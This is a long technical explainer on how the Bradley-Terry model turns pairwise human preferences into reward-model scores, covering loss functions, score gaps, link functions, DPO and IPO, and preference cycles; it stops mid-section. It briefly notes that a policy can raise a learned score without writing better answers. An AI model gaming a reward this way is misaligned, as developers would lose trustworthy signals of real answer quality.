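# What the Bradley-Terry Model Can and Cannot Represent in Reward Modelling

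## How does a reward model turn comparisons into scores?

A reward model, usually a large neural network, takes a prompt and an answer to it and returns a number called a score. Developers of language models use the score to train other models or to pick the best of several answers. They need it because many of the qualities people want in an answer are hard to define. No one has a rule for when an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful, but most readers can look at two answers and say which they like better. Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 and that limits what the scores can express.

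The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow requests. Annotators then compare two answers to each prompt and mark the better one, and the developer fits a reward model to these choices so that the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because the score is only a proxy for human judgement and a policy can learn to raise it without writing better answers.

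### The formula

Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and call $r_A - r_B$ the gap. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends on the gap and on nothing else:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the gap is zero. Statisticians use the term link function for a function that turns a gap into a probability of preference. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, start from an older form of the model, in which each item has a positive strength $\pi$ and A beats B with probability $\pi_A / (\pi_A + \pi_B)$. The two forms agree if the score is the logarithm of the strength.

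If answers A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the gap between A and B is 1, so people prefer A to B about 73% of the time. The same holds for B against C. The gap between A and C is 2, so people prefer A to C about 88% of the time. In odds, A beats B by 2.72 to 1 and B beats C by the same, so A beats C by the product, 7.39 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues recount that in 1955 the statistician I. J. Good started from the assumption that odds multiply in this way and derived the whole model from it.

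Multiplying the odds is a strong assumption about people's preferences, because the first two percentages then determine the third, whether or not anyone has compared A with C. If people chose A over C only 60% of the time, no three scores would reproduce all three results. If they preferred C to A, the preferences would form a cycle, which no scores can reproduce even roughly. With this assumption, the model needs only $n-1$ free numbers to describe all $n(n-1)/2$ separate preference probabilities among $n$ items (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For ten answers, that is nine numbers instead of 45.

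### Where the logistic curve comes from

Many S-shaped curves would do for a link function. One argument for the logistic curve begins with a picture of how a person makes a choice. Suppose that reading an answer leaves an impression of its quality, and that the impression varies from one reading to the next:

$$U_A = r_A + \varepsilon_A, \qquad U_B = r_B + \varepsilon_B$$

Here $U$ is a latent utility, an unobserved value that underlies the choice, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent random errors. The person picks whichever answer made the better impression. The distribution of the errors determines the link function.

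Let the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side, for which $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. With $\pi_A = e^{r_A}$, the chance that the impression of A stays below some level $u$ is $\exp(-\pi_A e^{-u})$, and likewise for B. Answer A wins if its impression lands at some $u$ while the impression of B lands lower. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second, and adding up over all levels $u$, gives

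$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \pi_A e^{-u} \exp\!\big(-(\pi_A + \pi_B)\,e^{-u}\big)\, du = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

The substitution $v = e^{-u}$ makes the integral elementary. Dividing the top and bottom of the result by $\pi_A$ gives $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, the Bradley-Terry formula.

Hamilton and colleagues report a reason, given by Thompson and Singh in 1967, why errors in judgement might follow a Gumbel distribution. If an impression is the largest of a great many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the Gumbel form for most familiar kinds of stimulus. If it is their average, the distribution tends to a Gaussian, which gives a rival model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. This reasoning can hardly settle which model suits people reading chatbot answers, but the choice may not matter much, because the two models usually fit data almost equally well.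 The case for Bradley-Terry, the logistic version, is largely convenience. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, but it does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

The derivation shows that the size of annotators' errors sets the unit for the scores. If those errors became twice as large while the annotators' underlying opinions stayed the same, the fitted scores would be half as far apart. The gap between two scores is therefore always relative to the noise in annotators' judgements, which the model assumes is the same for every answer.

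### Fitting the scores

No one observes the scores, so the developer has to work backwards from the choices. The method is maximum likelihood: find the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. For one comparison, in which an annotator chose answer $y_c$ over answer $y_r$ in response to prompt $x$, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of $\sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. What remains for each comparison is the training loss:

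$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))}\big)$$

Lambert notes that both forms appear in published work and are the same function. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 point and to 0.13 when it leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by 2. Training on each comparison therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, and the adjustment is strongest when the label contradicts the current scores.

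Opposing labels keep the gap between two answers' scores finite. If 73 of 100 people choose A over B, their labels widen the gap and the other 27 narrow it, and the two effects balance when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. In preference data for language models, a pair often has only one label, which alone would widen the gap without limit, so the size of the gap has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data. The loss never requires a rating of a single answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes training a reward model as logistic regression on differences in score.

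### Scores have no zero

Add the same constant $c$ to the score of every answer to a prompt. The gap does not move:

$$\sigma\big((r_A + c) - (r_B + c)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred to B and an 88% chance of being preferred to C. Adding 100 to all three scores doesn't change these probabilities. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether an answer that scores 5 on one prompt is better or worse than an answer that scores 3 on another.

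Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran into this when choosing prompts for a training run. In *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented recipe for training a language model, they used one public reward model to score the chosen and rejected answers in three well-known preference datasets.

| Dataset | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
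| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The chosen answers in HH-RLHF score far below the rejected answers in Arena Human Preference. Chang and colleagues warn against using this gap to rank the datasets, because Bradley-Terry scores from different datasets have no common zero point.

Much of policy training works even though the scores have no fixed zero. GRPO, the algorithm in the *Rufus-Air* recipe, compares each answer's score with those of other answers that the policy wrote to the same prompt, so a constant added to all the scores cancels out. Adjustments that developers make by hand can make the constant matter again. The same recipe lowers the scores of overlong answers, but only where the raw score is positive. Adding 10 points to every score would not change how well the reward model predicts human preferences, but it would change which answers receive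 the length penalty.

### The encoder and its last layer

Statisticians first used the Bradley-Terry model for things like chess players, who compete repeatedly and can each have their own strength. A language model's answers are nearly always new, so a reward model has to compute scores from the text. It uses one function for all prompts and answers, which lets it score text that no annotator has seen. Fang and colleagues classify reward models as Bradley-Terry models with covariates, in which measured properties of the items account for their strengths.

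The standard design reuses a language model. Developers take a trained one, remove the part that predicts the next word, and keep the rest as an encoder. The encoder reads the prompt and the answer together and produces a long list of numbers, the features, at the last token of the text. One linear layer turns the list into a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results:

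$$r(x, y) = w^\top h(x, y)$$

where $h(x, y)$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights. The weights are the same for every prompt and every answer. Some versions add a constant at the end, which cancels in every gap. The encoder also produces features at all the earlier tokens, and the standard recipe discards them, a waste that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. Encoders range from about 350 million parameters to 70 billion, and larger ones generally cope better with unfamiliar text, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Developers commonly go through the comparisons only once, Lambert writes, because a second pass invites the model to memorise them.

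### Three meanings of "linear"

People who write about reward models use "linear" for three different properties, and a proof about one may not apply to the others.

A *linear reward* is a fixed weighted sum of the features, as in the formula just given. Only the last layer has to be linear, so the relation between the words of an answer and its score can be as complex as the nonlinear encoder beneath it allows. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) interprets the features in this equation as separate dimensions of quality and the weights as their true importance. In early work on learning from preferences, researchers picked the features by hand, so linearity was a much stronger restriction than it is when a large network supplies them.

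*Linear log-odds* is a property of the link function. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B$$

Each extra point of gap adds one to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.72. The probability rises by less each time, from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% as the gap grows from 0 to 3. This relationship between gap and odds is an assumption about how people choose, and whether it holds doesn't depend on how the network computes $r$. Thurstone's model replaces it with a Gaussian link, and could be fitted with the same linear layer.

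A *linear objective* concerns the policy. In the standard set-up, developers train the policy $\pi$ (here a language model, not a strength) to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers the policy writes. The second is the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, weighted by $\beta$. Without the penalty, a policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages a score of 1, the same as a policy that always writes B, so the objective gives both policies the same value. If the developer instead cares about how often the policy beats answer C, always writing B is better. It wins 73% of the time, while splitting evenly between A and C wins 69%, the average of 88% and 50%. The preferred policy changes even though the scores and the link function are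 the same in both calculations. The recipe for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a language model with openly released weights, uses a win rate against a fixed reference answer as the reward on open-ended tasks.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information is the order of the answers from best to worst, while cardinal information also includes how much better one answer is than another. Suppose answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 in one case and 10, 1 and 0 in another. The ranking is the same in both cases, but A's lead over B is 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore predicts that 73% of people prefer A to B in the first case and more than 99.9% in the second.

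Comparison labels are ordinal, meaning they record only which response is better. The Bradley-Terry model uses how often people disagree to infer cardinal scores, which also represent how much better it is. A 73 to 27 split produces a modest gap in scores, and a 99 to 1 split produces a large one. The model assumes that a lopsided vote means each voter saw a large difference, which may not be true. Annotators could also state the degree of preference directly, with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", but according to Lambert, most developers who collect these labels keep only which response was preferred before training.

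Reward models are usually tested for accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the answer that people chose gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. A calibration test checks the probabilities that the model derives from those gaps. If the model is well calibrated, then across all the pairs for which it predicts 73%, the favoured answer wins about 73% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured both on a set of existing reward models and found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. The correlation was strong but imperfect, so a high place on a leaderboard does not guarantee gaps of the right size.

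### From psychophysics to language models

In 1927 Thurstone set out a way to build a scale from pairwise comparisons of objects such as weights and handwriting samples. He soon extended it to attitudes, which have no physical size to check the scale against. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1929 as a method for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Chess still uses the closely related Elo rating, in which a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

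*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the model into modern machine learning. Christiano and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The reward model scored every moment in a clip, and the sum of those scores replaced $r$ in the formula. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no ready-made reward. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks.

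They also adjusted the model where it fitted people badly. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the annotator could not compare. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error does not vanish when the gap in reward between the clips is large. This caps the predicted probability of a preference at 95%, whereas the standard reward-model loss for language models has no such cap.

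Researchers applied the method to summarising text and then to following instructions, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Four years later, Bradley-Terry is still the default for reward models that learn from comparisons. In the September 2026 edition of the book, Lambert writes that most preference tuning of language models relies on it, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the most common basis for a reward model's training objective.

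Preference tuning has become a smaller part of training language models. Developers now prefer to check answers with a program rather than use any learned score when they can, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains that they do so because a program costs almost nothing to run, always returns the same verdict on the same answer, and has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit.

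For open-ended tasks, a second competitor is the generative judge, a language model that writes an assessment of an answer and then gives a score or picks a winner. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a large set of human comparisons, calls Bradley-Terry reward models "conventional" to distinguish them from these judges. The evidence on which does better is mixed. Lambert finds that generative judges generally do worse on tests of reward models. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test on long answers, also reports that models that simply output a number hold most of the top places on the older RewardBench, but it finds generative judges ahead on reasoning.

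Developers who publish their methods tend to combine these rewards. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes a mixture of fixed rules, learned outcome reward models (a label that covers more than Bradley-Terry models) and generative judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative judge for tasks that are hard to verify. It also notes that companies document such practices only in part. Any estimate of how widely each type of reward is used is therefore a guess.

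*Rufus-Air* describes in more detail where a Bradley-Terry model fits into training. Its training has eight stages, and the rewards that are hardest to game generally come first. The Bradley-Terry model is used only in the last stage, on open-ended conversation, because Chang and colleagues regard it as the easiest reward to exploit. They excluded prompts with complicated instructions from that stage because they found that the reward model could not judge them reliably. This stage raised the policy's win rate against a reference model, as judged by another language model, from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

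Some generative judges still use the 1952 Bradley-Terry formula. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a judge that compares two answers directly, but trains it on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss much like the one for an ordinary reward model.

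## When does a score gap show how much better an answer is?

Suppose 1,000 people compare answers A and B, and 900 of them choose A. If each answer has its own score and there is nothing else to fit, the Bradley-Terry score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds in the vote. Here the odds are 9 to 1, so the gap is 2.20. If 990 people chose A, the gap would be 4.60, and if 999 did, it would be 6.91. Going from 900 votes to 990 therefore adds about as much to the gap as going from 990 to 999.

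Even in this case, the best one for treating a gap as a quantity, the gap measures how reliably people choose A, which may not be how much the choice matters to them. The gap also becomes hard to estimate as agreement approaches 100%. With 1,000 labels, the estimated gap is 6.91 if there is one dissenter, 6.21 if there are two, and infinite if there are none.

### Other link functions give other distances

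These gaps come from the logistic link. A developer who fits Thurstone's model, with its Gaussian link, to the same votes gets different gaps.

| Share choosing A | Gap, logistic link | Gap, Gaussian link |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

The two columns use different units, so only the ratios within a column are comparable. The gap at 99.9% is 3.1 times the gap at 90% under the logistic link and 2.4 times under the Gaussian link. Both models reproduce every vote in the table exactly, so we can't tell from the votes alone which ratio is right.

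Votes on a third answer could, in principle, show whether the logistic or the Gaussian link is right. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the logistic link predicts that 98.8% prefer A to C, and the Gaussian link predicts 99.5%. These predictions differ by only 7 people in 1,000, so telling them apart would take far more labels on one pair than developers normally collect.

Random errors in people's impressions can produce either link, but the errors need not come from people changing their minds. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that each annotator has a fixed personal bias about each answer and always picks the one that seems better to them. A 90 to 10 vote for A then means that one annotator in ten would choose B every time. But the same vote could come from annotators who all waver and each choose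 A nine times out of ten. The score gap is 2.20 in both cases, so it doesn't show which one produced the vote.

### One label per pair

Public chatbot leaderboards have many votes for each score. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ labels, but estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

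When a pair of answers has only one label, the observed share of labels favoring the chosen answer is always 100%, so training on that label alone would widen the gap without limit. The loss is only 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it keeps falling and reaches 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

Labels on other pairs can keep the gap finite. L. R. Ford found the condition for this in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it using a graph with an arrow from each answer to every answer it has beaten at least once. Maximum likelihood gives finite scores, unique up to an added constant, exactly when you can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows.

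Comparisons can fail to determine a score gap in two ways. If the answers fall into groups that nobody has compared with each other, the gap between the groups can take any value. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that linking the groups does not guarantee a solution, because an answer that has never lost still has no finite best score. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes the same failure as the model estimating some win probabilities as exactly 0 or 1.

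Suppose three answers have one label per pair: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. A never loses, so fitting the model pushes the gap between A and B up without limit. If one more label is added in which C beats A, the wins form a loop from A to B to C and back to A, and the best-fitting scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. The gap between A and B is now only 0.42, even though the new label doesn't compare A with B.

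Repeated labels make infinite scores unlikely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound for $n$ items whose comparisons link them all, with $L$ labels on each compared pair:

$$P(\text{finite scores exist}) \ge 1 - n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. For ten answers whose true scores span 2 points, 100 labels per pair put this probability above 99.9%. If the scores span 6.91 points, raising the bound to even 99% takes about 9,100 labels per pair. The bound is cautious because it requires both answers in every compared pair to win at least once.

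The gaps can still grow without limit when all the scores come from one network. If the network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights in its last layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair. The size of the gaps then depends on when the developer stops training, any penalty for large weights, and whether similar pairs have conflicting labels.

The same annotator choice can produce different score gaps, depending on the penalty. For a single label that favours A, a developer can add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} g^2$ to the loss, where $g$ is the gap and $\lambda$ is a weight the developer picks. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.63, which corresponds to an 84% chance of preferring A. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it is lowest at a gap of 3.36, or 97%.

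Conflicting labels on similar pairs are a better guide to the size of a gap, because they carry information about how often people prefer one answer to the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus the average mismatch between the true choice frequencies and the predicted ones, with more weight on pairs that occur more often. If some set of scores can reproduce the true frequencies, training finds the right gaps for the pairs that the data cover. Otherwise, it finds a compromise weighted towards the most common pairs.

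Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data for which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. A developer draws the chosen answer from one source and, independently, the rejected answer from another. The score is then

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources produce answer $y$. This suits developers who pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's instead of asking people. But the gap then measures how strongly an answer's traits point to one source over the other. Suppose the strong model opens 20% of its answers with a greeting, the weak model does so in 0.2%, and the greeting has no connection to the rest of the answer. Adding a greeting would raise the score by 4.8 points, more than the gap for a 99 to 1 vote, even if no reader cares about greetings.

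### Two attempts to repair the gap

Unlimited score gaps are a bigger problem for methods that don't train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to an implicit score, $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which rises as the probability that the policy $\pi$ writes the answer increases relative to that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

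Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if A wins every recorded comparison with B, the loss is lowest when the policy never writes B, however large the penalty weight $\beta$. Small samples make unanimous labels likely. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models suffer less because developers regularise them, which stops them from fitting the labels completely and keeps their score gaps finite.

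Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Training pulls $h$, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, towards a fixed target. If people vote on a pair many times and a share $p$ of them choose A, the best value of $h$ is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, this is 0.40 when 90% choose A, 0.49 at 99% and 0.499 at 99.9%. Near-unanimous votes no longer produce enormous gaps, but the gaps they do produce are almost identical. With one label per pair, every pair has the same target, however much better the chosen answer is.

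Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a few possible answers. With three answers and one label per pair, the DPO policy always gave the winning answer after training, at every penalty weight they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to the starting policy when the penalty was heavy.

Neither method can determine the score of an answer that never appears in the data, and nearly every answer a language model could write is missing from the data. Suppose a policy can write A, B or C, and annotators have compared only A with B. Both losses depend only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that writes the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that writes them 20%, 10% and 70% of the time.

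Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, found signs of this problem in practice. After DPO training, answers that belonged to entirely different prompts had implicit scores not much lower than those of the real rejected answers. They propose modelling the chance that an answer beats all others, rather than one opponent:

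$$P(y \text{ is best} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')}}$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, so changing any one score changes the probabilities. Hong and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood scores are unique, apart from a constant for each prompt. The proof assumes that people would only ever prefer answers from a finite set. It also requires knowing how often each answer would be the best of all, which no one can observe.

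The practical version of their energy-based method contrasts each chosen answer with its rejected partner and with answers borrowed from other prompts. Without the borrowed answers, it is identical to DPO. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 19.2% with this method, 17.4% with DPO and 13.0% with IPO. Adding a fixed margin to the DPO loss had a larger effect, raising DPO's win rate to 22.3%, and the energy-based method with the same margin reached 23.0%. These results support using borrowed answers, but the test didn't measure whether the score gaps are the right size. The method also needs more memory and computation. In a plain-language summary, Hong and colleagues describe Bradley-Terry as adequate for training ordinary reward models and limit their objection to DPO.

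### When only the order matters

In theory, a reward model can learn gaps of the right size even if each answer appears only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove this for a network that computes scores from fixed features. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true score must vary smoothly with the features, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the error in the predicted probabilities then shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as

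$$n^{-k/(k+d)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is larger for smoother scores. With $k = 4$ and 1,000 features, doubling the data lowers this term by only 0.3%. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but it offers no assurance about a dataset of realistic size.

A small error in a predicted probability can cause a large error in the score gap when the probability is near 0% or 100%. Raising the probability from 49.5% to 50.5% increases the gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98.5% to 99.5% increases it by 1.11. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers of similar quality.

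Sun and colleagues then argue that developers often don't need the gaps. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the better of any two answers to get the higher score, which they call order consistency. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 work as well for this purpose as scores of 2, 1 and 0, though the difference can matter when a policy trains on the scores. Sun and colleagues prove that a model which agrees with nearly all the labels must also get most of the true order right. The guarantee is weak, because it covers more than half of all pairs only if the model agrees with over 98% of the labels, and in their experiments between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong.

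If only the order of the answers matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two separate examples, a winner and a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. An answer's score is the classifier's log-odds that the answer is a winner. This method changes the size of the score gaps. If A beats B in 9 votes out of 10, a classifier free to fit both answers gives A a score of 2.20 and B a score of −2.20. The gap is 4.39, twice the Bradley-Terry gap for the same votes.

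They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and between 5,000 and 40,000 labels. An existing reward model labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, with more errors on pairs whose scores were close. Each newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and the existing reward model scored that answer.

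The classifiers did better overall, even though Sun and colleagues generated the labelling errors with a logistic curve, which made the Bradley-Terry assumption true in their simulation. The classifiers' performance also fell less as labelling errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Picking the best of 500 answers depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiment doesn't show which method gives more accurate score gaps.

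The choice of pairs also affected the quality of the reward models. They were often useless when both answers to a prompt came from the middle of the quality range, and much better when the best answer was paired with the worst. Pairs with a large difference in quality give cleaner labels for learning the order of the answers. The advice to compare similar answers serves a different aim, which is to measure the size of the gap.

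Comparing answers to different prompts worked even better in the standard set-up, where the two answers to one prompt were often alike. Such comparisons would also give scores a common zero across prompts, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot do. It is unclear whether people could make them, because the simulated annotator already had a single scale for all prompts, and a person may have no sensible way to judge whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law.

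### Near-certain preferences make other predictions unstable

Because odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model, how often people prefer A and B to a third answer, C, determines how often the model predicts they will prefer A to B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that this makes some predictions sensitive to small changes in the other preferences. In its example, people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. These odds, 99 to 1 and 1 to 49, multiply to about 2 to 1, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to B 67% of the time.

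Now suppose two training runs fit the preference for A over C slightly differently but give B the same score lead over C. The run that learns 98.01% for A over C predicts that 50% of people prefer A to B, while the run that learns 99.99% predicts 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for this case, but their formula gives 99.5%.) A difference of about 2 percentage points on A against C becomes a difference of 49.5 points on A against B. This happens because A's score lead over C is 3.90 in the first run and 9.21 in the second, and the whole difference carries over to the gap between A and B.

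Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same problem affects any smooth link function that rises steadily from 0 to 1, including Thurstone's. They also looked for it in Llama 3 8B, a language model they trained with DPO on invented preferences about animals. In one set of runs, 99% of the labels preferred dogs to cats, the share preferring cats to birds varied from run to run, and no label compared dogs with birds. Small changes in the data could shift how often the model chose one animal over the other in such an unlabelled pair from almost never to almost always. Some of these shifts occurred where the formula does not predict them, possibly because the model already had biases about animals.

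Developers can reduce the instability by weakening very strong preferences, but this represents them less faithfully. They can also ask annotators to rank three or more answers at a time. Xu and Kankanhalli show that the extension of Bradley-Terry to longer rankings is less sensitive, but the labels cost more to collect.

### What a gap can be trusted for

A developer with only one label per pair can still check the gaps together by testing calibration on held-out pairs. If the favoured answers win less often than the model predicts, the gaps are too large. As Thies and colleagues describe, pooled calibration tests can miss errors that cancel out. For example, a model might predict a 73% win rate for the favoured answer when the actual rate is 63% on coding prompts and 83% on creative writing. With equal numbers of each, the average matches the prediction, but the gaps are too large for coding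 and too small for creative writing.

How far to trust an individual gap depends on the labels behind it:

| Labels available | What the gap supports |
|---|---|
| Hundreds on the same pair, with dissent on both sides | An estimate of the log-odds of the vote, if the link function is right |
| A few per pair, in a well-connected set of comparisons | A finite estimate that leans on other pairs and on the rule that odds multiply |
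| One per pair, with scores from a shared network | A prediction of the order; the size is meaningful on average if calibration holds for that kind of prompt |
| Unanimous labels, with no conflicting evidence from similar pairs | The order only; the size reflects the penalty and the length of training |

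## Which preferences can no single score express?

Some preferences fit no set of scores, however many labels a developer collects and however large the network is. More labels help the developer estimate the gap between two scores only if some set of scores fits people's preferences.

### The loop condition

Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds of A over B, which the Bradley-Terry model sets equal to the gap $r_A - r_B$. Around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the scores cancel:

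$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds sum to zero around a loop of any length, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Xing (2026) proves the converse in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If the comparisons link all the answers and no preference is unanimous, Bradley-Terry scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. When they do, a developer could calculate the scores from the votes by setting one answer's score to zero and, for each other answer, adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from that answer to the one set to zero. Any chain between the two gives the same total.

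If people have compared every pair of answers, checking each triangle (a set of three answers) is enough to tell whether a single score can express their preferences. Ten answers form 45 pairs but have only nine free scores, so the preferences must meet 36 separate conditions. A linear last layer adds further restrictions.

### A cycle and a consistent ranking

Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each of the log-odds is $\ln 2$, so their sum around the loop is $3 \ln 2$, or about 2.08, whereas any single score would make it zero. Each answer wins one pairing and loses the other by the same margin, so the best single score rates all three equal and predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss is 1 bit per comparison, about 0.08 bits more than predicting the true percentages would give. Other scores can get at most two of the three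 majorities right.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. Odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, so the first two figures imply 98.8% for A over C. The loop sum is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, slightly further from zero than in the cycle. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 1.63, 0 and −1.63, which give the right order but predict 84%, 84% and 96% instead of 90% for each pair.

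Only the cycle violates transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. For preferences that are percentages, statisticians use a weak and a strong version of the rule. Both apply when $P(A \succ B)$ and $P(B \succ C)$ are at least one half:

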